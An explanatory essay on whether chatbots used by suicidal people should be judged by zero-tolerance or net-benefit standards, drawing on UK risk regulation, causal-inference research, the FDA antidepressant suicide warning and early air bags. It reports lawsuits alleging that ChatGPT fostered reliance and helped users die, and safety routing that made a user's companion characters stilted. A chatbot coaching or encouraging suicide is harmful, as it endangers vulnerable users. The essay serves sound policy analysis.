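# Zero-tolerance and net-benefit standards for chatbot harms to vulnerable users

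## Two standards for a product that helps some people and harms others

Companies build chatbots as general-purpose tools, but people also use them for emotional support. OpenAI reports that over a million people a week talk to its chatbot, ChatGPT, about suicide. *ChatGPT and suicide* (Open Access Government, 2025) explains that a chatbot lets them speak anonymously and without fear of forced hospitalisation. Some users credit a chatbot with keeping them alive, and some families blame one for a death. Safety regulators have long faced the problem of how to judge a product that may prevent some deaths and cause others.

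Scout Stephen, a 26-year-old dog walker in Providence, Rhode Island, is one of the users who say ChatGPT helped them. During a crisis around the winter holidays of 2024, her therapist was on vacation, her friends were unavailable, and a call to a crisis hotline left her feeling more alone. She turned to ChatGPT and kept talking to it almost every day. She told Alexa Gagosz of the Boston Globe, whose article appears on a blog as The Urban Mermaid's *She says ChatGPT saved her life* (2025), that it has stopped her from killing herself several times. Austin Gordon, another ChatGPT user, died by suicide at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on it, according to 404 Media's *'Tell Everyone'*. His family's lawsuit against OpenAI blames the chatbot for helping him die.

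Suppose that both accounts are true, and that ChatGPT has saved more people like Stephen than it has killed people like Gordon. Under a zero-tolerance standard, a product or feature is unacceptable if it causes even one serious harm of a given kind, whatever good it does elsewhere, so ChatGPT fails because of Gordon's death. Under a net-benefit standard, a product is acceptable if it prevents more harm than it causes, so ChatGPT passes. One well-documented case can be enough to fail a product under zero tolerance, but testimonials and lawsuits, however many there are, are not enough to apply the net-benefit standard, because grateful users and bereaved families can both be mistaken about what the chatbot did, and nobody has counted either group.

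### Outputs and outcomes

A zero-tolerance rule can cover what a chatbot writes (its outputs) or what happens to the people who use it (the outcomes). Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specialises in suicide, makes this distinction in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025). She expects a chatbot never to advise anyone on how to die, goad a person to act, glamorise suicide or agree that a life is not worth living, but she does not expect every user to survive. She points out that roughly 10% of Americans who died by suicide had seen a mental health professional within the previous week, and that those deaths alone do not show that the professional did anything wrong.

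A company has far more control over what its chatbot says than over what happens to users. It can train a model not to give a forbidden reply, test for that reply before release and search the logs for failures afterwards. Whether a user lives also depends on illness, family, treatment and luck, most of which the company never sees. Every chatbot that large numbers of suicidal people use would fail a standard that allowed no deaths among users, and so would every psychiatric ward. A rule against any death that the chatbot caused is fairer, but applying it requires someone to establish causation.

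Even a zero-tolerance rule that covers only outputs is hard to meet. About 1.2 million people a week send ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If it gave a forbidden reply to one in a million of them, about 60 people a year would still receive one, and Freedenthal thinks nobody yet knows whether training can remove such replies entirely. So anyone who proposes such a rule also has to say what the penalty for a single breach would be, since a compulsory repair is very different from withdrawing the whole product.

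### Positions between the two standards

In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out a compromise between two standards in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. An "equity-based" criterion gives everyone a right to some level of protection, and a "utility-based" one compares the benefits of a safety measure with its cost. HSE uses both because, in its view, equity rules often rest on unrealistic worst cases, while utility rules set no limit on the risk that one person may have to bear. Above a certain level, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional cases. Below that level, people may accept the risk in return for benefits, provided that whoever creates it keeps it down. For the public, the upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and a chance under 1 in a million a year is considered broadly acceptable.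 These figures are guidelines, and HSE (2025) has said that it does not intend to change the framework's principles.

For a chatbot, this becomes net benefit subject to a cap on harm to any one group, and the result depends heavily on how the groups are defined. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025, according to The Boston Globe's *She was lonely and depressed. Her ‘beautiful little AI family’ changed everything* (2025). In a hypothetical case where it caused 800 deaths a year among 800 million people, the average risk would be 1 in a million, at the edge of what HSE regards as trivial. If all 800 deaths were among two million suicidal users, their risk would be 1 in 2,500, four times HSE's upper limit.

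Medical statisticians have a formal version of these standards. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) looks for the treatment policy that does the most good while keeping the share of people it harms below a preset threshold. The resulting rule is to treat a given kind of patient only when *b* − *λh* is greater than zero, where *b* is the average benefit to patients of that kind, *h* is the share of them whom the treatment would harm, and *λ* is a penalty that rises as the threshold is lowered. When *λ* is zero, the rule is the net-benefit standard. As *λ* grows without limit, the rule becomes zero tolerance, because any harm outweighs any benefit.

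Between its two limits, HSE requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 English judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* contrasts this with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure goes ahead only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, it goes ahead unless its costs are grossly disproportionate to its benefits, so a company may have to pay more for a safeguard than its estimated benefits are worth. HSE acknowledges that some harm will still occur. Applying ALARP to chatbots means comparing a product with a safer chatbot instead of with no chatbot. A product that saved ten times as many people as it killed would still fail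 if a cheap fix could have prevented the deaths.

Some safeguards also have drawbacks for users. Lonnie DiNello, a graduate student in Connecticut with a long history of depression, created a family of companion characters with OpenAI's GPT-4o model. During a virtual ceremony, she told the characters that they had brought her back from "the edge of despair", The Boston Globe reports. In September 2025, OpenAI was routing some sensitive conversations to its newer GPT-5. Her characters became stilted and referred her to professionals or a crisis line, and that autumn she struggled again with her studies and an eating disorder. Winter was also approaching, so it is unclear how much the change contributed. HSE's framework requires officials to weigh the risk that a measure reduces against any new risk it creates.

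Freedenthal would rather a suicidal person talked to ChatGPT than to nobody, but only if OpenAI can train it not to enable, encourage or coach suicide. Her position is close to zero tolerance for a few named acts, such as giving information about methods, and net benefit for everything else. Anyone with the transcript can check for the named acts, and banning them takes little away from users like Stephen. But a chatbot can avoid all of them and still agree too readily with a despairing person. For that reason, the psychiatrist Allen Frances, whom Freedenthal quotes, would keep suicidal patients off chatbots altogether.

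### Precaution and the Delaney Clause

Regulators often have to act before anyone has established what a product does. The precautionary principle is the view that a serious possible harm justifies restriction before there is proof of it. Ahteensuu (2022) describes a traditional division between its weak and strong forms. The best-known weak form is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement, which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The usual example of the strong form is the Wingspread statement, agreed in 1998 by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. As quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it says that precautionary measures "should be taken" against threats to health or the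 environment even without established cause and effect, and that the proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof. The weak form would allow a government to require crisis safeguards in chatbots without waiting for trials, while the strong form would require OpenAI to show that ChatGPT is safe for suicidal people before letting them use it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong form because restrictions carry risks of their own, so a regulator who applied the principle consistently could neither act nor refrain from acting. His objection applies well to chatbots. If Stephen is right about herself, taking ChatGPT away might have killed her. The "maximin" rule, a more exact version of precaution, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. It gives no answer here either, because the worst result is a death whether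 or not the chatbot is available.

Zero tolerance concerns what a regulator does once the evidence is in, whereas precaution concerns how much evidence it needs. One US law, the Delaney Clause of 1958, applies zero tolerance almost literally. *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3 under the Delaney Clause* (2025), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the clause prohibits additives that cause cancer in humans or animals, even where the risk to humans is low or absent. Congress wrote the same rule into the law on colour additives in 1960. On 15 January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) invoked it to revoke its authorisation of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines, because two studies had found cancer in male rats at high doses. The FDA did so "as a matter of law", while stating in the same notice that the hormonal mechanism responsible does not occur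 in humans and that the available science does not support claims of a risk to people. It gave food makers until January 2027 to reformulate and drug makers until January 2028.

Once an additive is found to cause cancer, the clause makes its dose, mechanism and benefit irrelevant to the decision. Society loses little from this when the benefit is brighter icing, but a chatbot's benefits may include saving lives. One feature of the clause is worth copying: Congress named a single harm and specified what would count as proof of it.

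### Saved, killed or neither

The net-benefit standard depends on what would have happened to the same person without the product, or with a different version of it. If the outcome is life or death, there are four kinds of user. Peña (2023), in *On the Probability of Immunity*, calls the corresponding kinds of patient immune, doomed, benefited and harmed.

| Type of user | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Among users, looks the same as |
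|---|---|---|---|
| Lives either way (immune) | Lives | Lives | Saved |
| Dies either way (doomed) | Dies | Dies | Killed |
| Saved by the chatbot (benefited) | Dies | Lives | Immune |
| Killed by the chatbot (harmed) | Lives | Dies | Doomed |

We can observe each person in only one of the middle columns, either with the chatbot or without it. Stephen used ChatGPT and lived, so she is either immune or saved. Gordon used it and died, so he was either doomed or killed. A transcript can make one answer much more plausible than the other, but it cannot show what would have happened without ChatGPT. The same problem arises with groups. As *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016) notes, treated patients who survive are a mixture of people whom the treatment protected and people who would have survived without it.

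Sophie Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT before she died by suicide. Her mother, Laura Reiley, argues in Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that without it, more of Sophie's distress would have reached her friends, her therapist or her parents, and "she might be alive today". Yet Reiley does not believe that ChatGPT caused the death, according to Central Florida Public Media's *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (2026). That distinction is natural, but the table does not make it. If Sophie would have lived without ChatGPT, she belongs in the bottom row. A list of forbidden outputs would not cover Reiley's complaint either, because it is about conversations that Sophie never had with other people. Stephen, by contrast, had already tried her therapist, her friends and the hotline.

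A randomised trial gets around part of the problem by comparing groups. Suppose, ignoring chance variation, that 100 of 100,000 suicidal people would die within a year without a chatbot and 90 would die with one. A trial could in principle detect the ten fewer deaths. But product A might have saved ten people and killed none, while product B saved 60 and killed 50, and their trials would have the same results. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that outside degenerate cases even unlimited trial data can only bound the number of people a treatment harms, not determine it. In this example, the chatbot could have killed anywhere from 0 to 90 people and saved from 10 to 100. Peña shows that a trial can reveal the share who benefit if no one is immune, but that condition fails here because most suicidal people survive with or without a chatbot.

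Knowing more about the users narrows the range. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 users are minors, with 10 deaths among them without the chatbot and 15 with it, while deaths among the adults fall from 90 to 75. The totals are still 100 and 90, but the chatbot must have caused at least five deaths among minors. It passes the net-benefit standard but could easily fail a cap on harm to minors.

Kallus thinks the difference between A and B should plainly affect decisions. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) argues against basing decisions on it, using the example of a doctor who cannot know before prescribing an antibiotic whether it would harm this patient. That seems right for a user choosing between A and B with no other information, since the risk of death is the same with either. The argument is less convincing for the company, because a better version of product B might prevent its 50 deaths, and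 the company can search the transcripts for what went wrong. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save will prefer A on moral grounds too.

### At-risk users and the focus on suicide

At-risk users are people whose age, illness or crisis makes serious harm from a conversation more likely, especially people thinking of suicide. They include children and people with psychosis, and someone can suddenly become at risk after a bereavement. Age alone can raise the standard the public demands. According to HSE, Britain introduced licences for commercial adventure activities after four young people died canoeing at Lyme Bay in 1993, although the historic risk of death was low.

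Freedenthal mentions that chatbots may also cause delusions, dependency and isolation. Suicide dominates the debate partly because death is irreversible and easy to define, and partly because the conversations leave a written record that a family can take to court. By December 2025 she counted 11 suicides publicly linked to chatbots since March 2023, and eight families suing OpenAI over a suicide or a mental health crisis. Unlike the people in these cases, most of those whom a chatbot may have saved have not been publicly identified, and some would not know it themselves. Counting is also hard because suicide is common. About 720,000 people died by suicide worldwide in 2023, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicides among them in any year, whatever the product does.

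## Antidepressants and the suicide warning

Doctors face a similar problem with antidepressants, because many people who take them are already at raised risk of suicide. Some patients recover on the drug, while others become suicidal soon after starting it, and their doctors often cannot tell whether the drug or the illness is responsible. But hundreds of randomised trials run by drug companies show that the effect of antidepressants on suicidal thoughts and behaviour depends on age. The FDA kept the drugs on the market and added a prominent warning about young patients. Researchers still disagree about whether the warning itself has led to more suicides.

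### How the FDA weighs a drug

The FDA approves a drug for a specific condition and group of patients when it judges that the benefits to that group outweigh the risks. Its reviewers consider how serious the condition is, what other treatments exist, how strong the evidence of benefit and harm is, and whether instructions to doctors could reduce the harm. This is a net-benefit standard applied to one group at a time, so the FDA can approve a drug for adults but not for children. Doctors may still prescribe a drug outside its approved uses. The FDA has approved only certain antidepressants for children and teenagers, but doctors commonly prescribe others to these patients, according to Kaiser Permanente's *FDA Advisories for Antidepressants* (2026).

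Drug labels list serious risks in a section called "Warnings and Precautions". A boxed warning, or "black box" warning, is more conspicuous, and Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* describes it as the strongest the FDA can require. The agency can also list a contraindication, which means that doctors should not give the drug to certain patients at all, but it did not do this for antidepressants in children. MDedge reports that FDA researchers said the new label encouraged prescribers to "balance this risk with clinical need".

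Under a boxed warning, a doctor who has examined the patient still decides whether to prescribe the drug, and relatives are asked to watch for signs of danger. A suicidal person who opens ChatGPT has usually had no such examination.

### Opposite effects at different ages

In 1991 an FDA committee found no clear evidence of a link between antidepressants and suicide. In October 2002 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast a documentary about self-harm and suicidal behaviour among people taking paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Seroxat in Britain and Paxil in the United States. The FDA then asked manufacturers for the results of their trials in children.

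Tarek Hammad and colleagues at the FDA pooled 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo. The relative risk was 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). No one in the trials died by suicide. Hammad's group expected one to three extra cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour per 100 patients treated, according to FDAnews' *Antidepressants May Increase Suicide Risk in Children, Says Article*. The FDA ordered the boxed warning in October 2004, and it appeared on labels early in 2005.

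These trials cannot show whether antidepressants cause or prevent deaths among children. In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, a commentary written with George Dawson, Pies (2026) points out that most industry trials exclude actively suicidal people, who might have the most to gain. Pies also objects to the measure "suicidality" because it combines passing thoughts with serious attempts, and suicidal thoughts are a poor predictor of later suicide.

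The FDA next asked eight manufacturers for their placebo-controlled trials in adults. Stone, Laughren and colleagues, in *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (2009), analysed 372 trials, which followed 99,231 participants for about eight weeks on average. Raters classified each possible event without knowing which treatment the person had received. They counted eight suicides, 134 suicide attempts, 10 cases of preparation and 378 cases of suicidal thoughts alone.

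For the whole group, the odds ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 0.85 (0.71 to 1.02). An odds ratio is the odds of an event on the drug divided by the odds on placebo, so a figure below 1 favours the drug. Anyone who saw only this figure would have concluded that antidepressants were harmless or slightly protective. Among the 77,207 participants with psychiatric conditions, however, the results varied greatly with age:

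| Age | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour: odds ratio (95% interval) | Suicidal behaviour only: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.62 (0.97–2.71) | 2.30 (1.04–5.09) |
| 25–64 | 0.79 (0.64–0.98) | 0.87 (0.58–1.29) |
| 65 and over | 0.37 (0.18–0.76) | 0.06 (0.01–0.58) |

Antidepressants roughly doubled the odds of suicidal behaviour in young adults, made no clear difference in midlife and greatly reduced the odds in old age. Some of the confidence intervals are wide because there were few events. But the odds ratio for suicidal behaviour also fell steadily, by 4.6% with each year of age, so the pattern does not depend on how the analysts divided the age groups. In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to patients under 25 and added a statement that depression itself increases the risk of suicide.

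The overall figure looked reassuring largely because only 8% of the participants were under 25. Suppose that all patients are under 65 and that 1% of those in every age group would become suicidal on placebo. With the odds ratios in the table, the drug would reduce the total number of suicidal patients if fewer than about a quarter of all patients were under 25, and increase it if more were, even though its effect on each patient would be the same. A chatbot trial in middle-aged adults could be just as misleading about teenagers, and a chatbot's average effect could change from good to bad only because its users became younger.

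Even 99,231 participants were too few to settle the effect on deaths. Only eight died by suicide, so the odds ratio of 2.13 had a confidence interval from 0.41 to 10.99. Studies of health registers can follow far more people, and Pies reads the patient-level evidence as showing protection in adults and no increase in completed suicide among the young. Other observational data, however, show more suicides among adolescents taking these drugs. Neither result is conclusive, because doctors tend to prescribe antidepressants to the most ill patients, who are more likely to die whether or not the drug helps them.

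A doubled risk of suicidality does not by itself rule out treating a child. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* asks how many children would have to benefit to justify harming one more. Stone, Mosholder and Hammad (2026) report in *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* that in 232 trials of treatment for depression, about 15% of patients improved because of the drug rather than a placebo response. If the same were true of children, then for every 50 treated, about 7.5 would improve because of the drug and one would become suicidal because of it. Under the formula *b* − *λh* from the previous section, treatment would then pass only if one case of suicidality counted for less than 7.5 improvements. The true limit is probably lower, because antidepressants work less well in children.

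### The claim that the warning cost lives

The FDA meant the warning to make doctors watch young patients more closely. Critics of the warning argue that doctors stopped treating them instead. Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) made this case in a systematic review in *Health Affairs*, *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*. They screened 1,841 reports, according to HCPLive, and found 34 studies of depression and suicide-related outcomes after the warnings. They kept the 11 whose designs met their criteria for reducing bias.

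Much of this research uses interrupted time series analysis. Researchers fit a trend to the years before a policy, project it forward, and treat the difference between the projection and what happened as the policy's effect. This is better than comparing one year before with one year after because it accounts for existing trends, but it cannot separate the policy's effect from the effects of other changes at about the same time.

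Several of the 11 studies found significant falls in depression care, followed by marked increases in suicide deaths and in a proxy for suicide attempts. The only study that measured whether doctors monitored patients for suicidality found no increase in monitoring, and HCPLive reports that under 5% of patients received the monitoring the FDA had advised. According to HMP Global Learning Network, Soumerai and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a single study. They also acknowledge other possible influences on suicide in those years, including opioids, social media and the 2008 recession, according to Patient Care Online (2024). All 11 studies examine the same series of warnings over much the same years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 11 independent tests would be.

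In a 2026 article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, Arif Khan, Anshu Arora and Aishwarya Prasad claim that the warning led to 2,365 excess deaths among children and 3,593 among young adults. They argue that, because of the warning, doctors who prescribed an antidepressant before a patient's suicide could expect a malpractice suit, while those who had not prescribed one could cite the warning in their defence. As a result, they say, doctors diagnosed less depression and treated fewer patients, and more young people died. They want the FDA to move the information from the box to the "Warnings and Precautions" section.

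They do not explain how they calculated either total, and they do not estimate how many deaths there would have been without the warning. They report that the suicide rate among 10- to 14-year-olds has tripled since 2001–2005. Stone and colleagues published figures in reply showing that by 2018 the rate had roughly tripled for girls but only doubled for boys, whose rate has since fallen.

Stone and colleagues also have a stake in the matter. Stone led the 2009 analysis of adult trials, Hammad led the paediatric one, and all three have worked at the FDA. They first correct Khan's description of the trial evidence as inconclusive and not statistically significant. The pooled paediatric result was significant, with a *p*-value below 0.002. In a rejoinder also published by the Cato Institute, Khan's side answers that the results for several individual drugs were not significant, and that the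 trials of bupropion (sold as Wellbutrin) recorded no suicidal thoughts. But trials of a single drug included too few children to reliably detect a doubling of a 2% risk, which is why they were pooled. The argument about bupropion is stronger, since the drug carries the warning only because it belongs to the class.

Khan's side also complains that Stone refused to share the data behind the adult analysis. Independent researchers should be able to check evidence this important, but the refusal isn't evidence that the results are wrong. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry conclude in *Duty to Warn* (2020) that the trials justify the warning. They also conclude that a study reporting no extra risk for young people on the antidepressant fluoxetine probably used an invalid measure.

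### From fewer prescriptions to more deaths

Khan is right only if the warning reduced treatment, the reduction lasted, and the lost treatment caused enough deaths to raise the national suicide rate.

There is good evidence that treatment fell. The Hospitalist reports that primary care doctors diagnosed 44% fewer new cases of depression in children after the warning, although diagnoses had been rising for years. The studies in Soumerai's review found that antidepressant use fell by between 20% and 50%. Stone and colleagues accept that prescribing to young people fell by about 20% between early 2005 and the end of 2007, but they doubt that the label was responsible. The documentaries, press coverage and lawsuits came before the label. Manufacturers also cut promotional spending by about 35% between 2004 and 2006 as popular brands lost their patents, and in 2005 prescribing fell in every age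 group up to 54.

Soumerai's group considers whether the warning also put doctors off treating older adults, in which case we should expect a fall across age groups. The data do not separate these explanations. The FDA's actions and the surrounding publicity probably discouraged some treatment, but moving the warning to another part of the label now would not undo the publicity. Stone and colleagues point out that the move would not obviously protect doctors from lawsuits either, because lawyers could still find the warning on the label.

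Prescribing to young people was back at its 2004 level in 2011. From 2016 to 2022 it grew by 43% among those aged 12 to 17 and by 47% among those aged 18 to 25, yet suicide rates remained well above those of 2004. This recovery does not prove that the warning's effect had ended, because depression may have become more common and prescribing might have risen further without the warning. But Khan would have to show that a large shortfall persisted while doctors were prescribing more antidepressants to young people than ever.

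The claim that lost treatment led to deaths is weaker still. Only about 30% of people who die by suicide had contact with mental health services in the previous year, and more than a third had no contact with healthcare at all. Many of the others had conditions such as schizophrenia or addiction, for which antidepressants are not the main treatment. Stone and colleagues conclude that changes in prescribing could affect only a small fraction of suicides. Their figures might understate the problem if the warning frightened families away from doctors altogether, because those young people would be counted as having had no contact. Even then, an antidepressant would not have worked for most of the patients who lost one.

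### Timing, comparison groups and Europe

If the warning caused thousands of deaths, suicide rates should have risen when treatment fell. But between 2004 and 2007, suicide rates fell by 46% among girls aged 10 to 14, 30% among girls aged 15 to 19, 29% among boys aged 10 to 14, and 13% among boys aged 15 to 19. Stone and colleagues emphasize this decline, but 2004 was an unusual year. The rate for the younger girls had jumped, and in 2007 it was only 5% lower than in 2003. Khan suggests in a rejoinder that the fall continued an earlier decline. That fits the boys, whose rates had been falling slowly, better than the younger girls, whose rate was slightly higher in 2003 than in 1999.

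An influential 2007 paper by Robert Gibbons and colleagues made the timing look much more favourable to the warning's critics than it was. It showed a fall in adolescent prescriptions beside a rise in adolescent suicides, but the two graphs covered different periods, and suicides rose in 2004, before prescriptions fell in 2005. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* also criticises the paper for linking the two. Both Soumerai's supporters and Khan still cite the 2007 paper.

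Khan's side now argues for a delayed effect, partly because pharmacies went on dispensing bottles with old labels. Old labels could explain a delay of months, or perhaps a year or two, but the steep rise among girls began in 2013–2014, more than eight years after the warning. A delay also fits poorly with Khan's own explanation that doctors feared lawsuits, because those doctors would have reacted to the news in 2004. Soumerai, whose review Khan cites in support, describes the effects on treatment and suicide as "sudden, simultaneous, and sweeping".

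Khan and colleagues compare young people with adults aged 55 and over, whom the warning does not cover and whose suicide rate rose much less. Stone and colleagues reply that between 2001 and 2021 the rates for men aged 55 to 64 and women aged 55 to 74 rose by 25% to 44%, which they call comparable to the rise among adolescents. That is true for boys aged 15 to 19, whose rate rose by 27%, but the rate for girls of that age doubled, so Khan and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point, at least for girls.

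People just over the age limit are a more useful comparison, because they are similar to those just under it in most other ways. The warning has covered patients up to 24 since 2007. In Stone and colleagues' tables, the suicide rate rose from 2007 to 2017 by 61% among women aged 20 to 24 and by 42% among women aged 25 to 29. Among men, it rose by 30% in the younger group and 32% in the older one. Most of the younger group's increase was therefore matched among people the warning did not cover. The warning could still account for part of the difference among women, and if doctors also became more cautious with patients in their late twenties, the comparison would miss some of the warning's effect.

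Both sides also cite Europe as evidence. European labels state that antidepressants should not be used in under-18s, which is stricter than the American warning, yet suicide rates among Europeans aged 15 to 19 fell from 2011 to 2022. Stone and colleagues say Khan's theory predicts the opposite. Khan replies that the European text is not boxed and lets doctors prescribe when a patient needs the drug. After the European warnings, the share of young people using antidepressants each year rose from 0.7% to 1.1% in Britain and from 0.6% to 1.0% in Denmark between 2005–2006 and 2012.

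The study behind those numbers also found that use recovered in the United States, so a lasting American shortfall in prescribing cannot easily explain why American and European suicide rates diverged. The rejoinder also concedes that Britain has had unfavourable youth suicide trends, even though prescribing rose there and it had no boxed warning. The two continents differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of a warning label.

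### What before-and-after data can show

A before-and-after study is most convincing when the policy would affect the outcome directly and the outcome changes abruptly. New depression diagnoses had been rising but dropped suddenly soon after a warning about treating depression, which is reasonable evidence that the warning or its publicity had an effect. The evidence on suicide is weaker because the warning would affect it less directly, suicide has many causes, and the rise came years later. Suicide is also so rare among girls aged 10 to 14 that the rate can jump from one year to the next. Their rate in 2024 was 2.4 times the 2004 rate but 4.2 times the 2003 rate, so starting from 2003 instead of 2004 nearly doubles the apparent harm.

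Before-and-after data can also count against a theory, and Stone and colleagues say they use them this way. If a theory requires low prescribing and high suicide to occur together, years in which both rose are evidence against it. But this does not show that the warning caused no deaths, since larger changes could easily hide a real effect of a few dozen deaths a year. Stone and colleagues also observe that prescribing and suicide rose together in 13 of 20 age and sex groups. This does not show that antidepressants cause suicide, because doctors prescribe more when more people are depressed.

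Khan's rejoinder calls it "methodologically difficult" to establish a causal link. It proposes removing the boxed warning, letting prescribing return to normal and seeing what happens to suicide rates. This would be another before-and-after comparison with the same weaknesses. Supporters of the warning could attribute a fall in suicides to other changes in young people's lives, and critics could explain a rise the same way. Introducing a change region by region in random order would give a much clearer answer, but it would be hard to arrange for a national drug label.

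The evidence supports the claim that the FDA's warnings and the publicity around them reduced care for some young people, but not the figure of nearly 6,000 deaths. It also gives little reason to think the warnings achieved their purpose of closer monitoring. Neither defenders nor critics of the warnings can therefore show whether they did more good than harm.

### Removing a warning

On 13 January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove a suicide warning from the labels of three weight-loss drugs, Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound. All three are GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite. The warning was in the "Warnings and Precautions" section rather than in a boxed warning, and was there because the FDA had seen reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour with older weight-loss medicines.

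The FDA opened an investigation in July 2023 after receiving reports about the GLP-1 drugs themselves. Its first review of the trials found no link, but there were so few cases that the estimate was very uncertain. The agency then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials covering 107,910 patients and again found no increased risk. It also examined insurance claims from 2,243,138 people with type 2 diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or another diabetes drug. Comparing two treatments for the same illness reduces the problem that sicker people are more likely to be treated. The rate of intentional self-harm was no higher among GLP-1 users, including those with obesity.

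The trial data on GLP-1 drugs and on antidepressants in adults are similar in size, at about 108,000 and 99,000 people, but the FDA treated the two warnings differently because of what the data showed. The GLP-1 warning came from experience with other drugs, and the trials did not support it, whereas the antidepressant warning came from randomised trials of antidepressants, and later trials in young adults strengthened it. Khan wants the FDA to demote the antidepressant warning because of how the label affects doctors, which neither set of trials examined. Bupropion is a closer precedent. In 2016 the FDA removed its separate boxed warning about psychiatric side effects after a large trial found no increase in serious ones.

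The FDA has announced no similar change to the antidepressant suicide warning, which Kaiser Permanente's patient guide still described as current on 31 July 2026. RAPS's *FDA panel debates label change on SSRI use during pregnancy* reports that several members of an FDA panel called for an additional warning about the risks to mother and fetus of using SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant, during pregnancy.

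Khan's rejoinder presents Britain's unboxed label for the antidepressant sertraline as a model, but Britain is now adding a boxed warning of its own. On 15 October 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) announced in *Antidepressants* (2026) that patient leaflets will carry one about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, covering patients of all ages. The agency acted after an expert group heard from patients and bereaved families who doubted that the existing leaflets were clear enough, and it stresses that the risk is not new. Patients will also receive a card and, from 2027, a separate leaflet on the benefits and risks of treatment, with advice not to stop taking the medicine before speaking to a health professional.

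## Air bags that saved adults and killed children

Like antidepressants, the first air bags that American car makers installed in large numbers had opposite effects at different ages, saving many adults but making the front seat more dangerous for children. Car makers could change the air bag more easily than a drug company could remove the suicide risk from an antidepressant without changing the rest of the drug. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, eventually got them to change it.

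### Why the first air bags were dangerous

A frontal air bag has to fill in less than 50 milliseconds, before a person in a severe crash starts to leave the seat. In the early 1980s fewer than 15% of Americans wore seat belts, so the federal standard required the bag to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man when the car hit a barrier at 30 mph. Some bags that passed this test opened with great force. According to NHTSA's *Air Bags and On-Off Switches*, the force is greatest in the first two to three inches and can kill anyone that close when the bag opens.

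A rear-facing seat in the front always put an infant close to the air bag. Unrestrained children slid forward when the driver braked, and short drivers often sat near the steering wheel. The bags also opened in minor crashes. On 15 October 1995, Robert Sanders, a Baltimore lawyer, was tuning his van's radio and failed to stop in time at a red light. His van hit the vehicle in front at 9.3 mph, according to Multinational Monitor's *Destroy the Dummy, Destroy the Child*, and the air bag killed his seven-year-old daughter, Alison. The Los Angeles Times' *A Father's Grief Led to Proposed New Air Bags* reports that her two brothers, in the back seat, were unhurt.

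Laboratory simulations had pointed to the danger in the 1970s, but NHTSA concluded in 1980 that air bags would, on balance, protect small children. Kahane (2006) acknowledges in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, a study for the agency, that NHTSA was still telling the public in May 1995 that air bags protected most children.

### The balance by seat and age

According to NHTSA's *The Safety Problem*, air bags had saved an estimated 1,664 people by November 1996, and investigators had identified 51 people killed by them. That is about 33 people saved for each death. The ratio was 79 to 1 for drivers (1,500 saved and 19 killed) but 5 to 1 for front-seat passengers (164 saved and 32 killed). Of the 32 passengers killed, 31 were children. Nine of the children were infants in rear-facing seats, and 18 were wearing no restraint. Two were wearing both lap and shoulder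 belts, so buckling up would not have saved every child.

NHTSA also projected that if every car and light truck had these bags and nothing else changed, the bags would save 2,302 drivers and 714 passengers aged 13 or over each year, and kill 128 younger children. Under a net-benefit standard, the driver and passenger bags together would pass, with 2,888 more people alive each year. Even the passenger bag alone would pass, by 586 lives. Removing the passenger bag to meet a zero-tolerance standard would save the 128 children, but the 714 older passengers would die.

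The figure of 128 leaves out any children whom the bags might save in severe crashes. Kahane measured the two effects together by using the driver as a control. For several years, many models had an air bag only for the driver, and then the manufacturer added one for the passenger. The driver's protection stayed the same, so a change in the number of child deaths per driver death should reflect the passenger bag. The ratio rose by 47% (95% confidence interval 17% to 85%), but not at every age:

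| Child's age | Child deaths per driver death, no passenger bag | Child deaths per driver death, original passenger bag | Change in child's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 1.48 | 4.56 | +208% |
| 1–5 | 0.98 | 2.25 | +129% |
| 6–10 | 0.73 | 1.00 | +37% |
| 11–12 | 0.93 | 0.45 | −51% |

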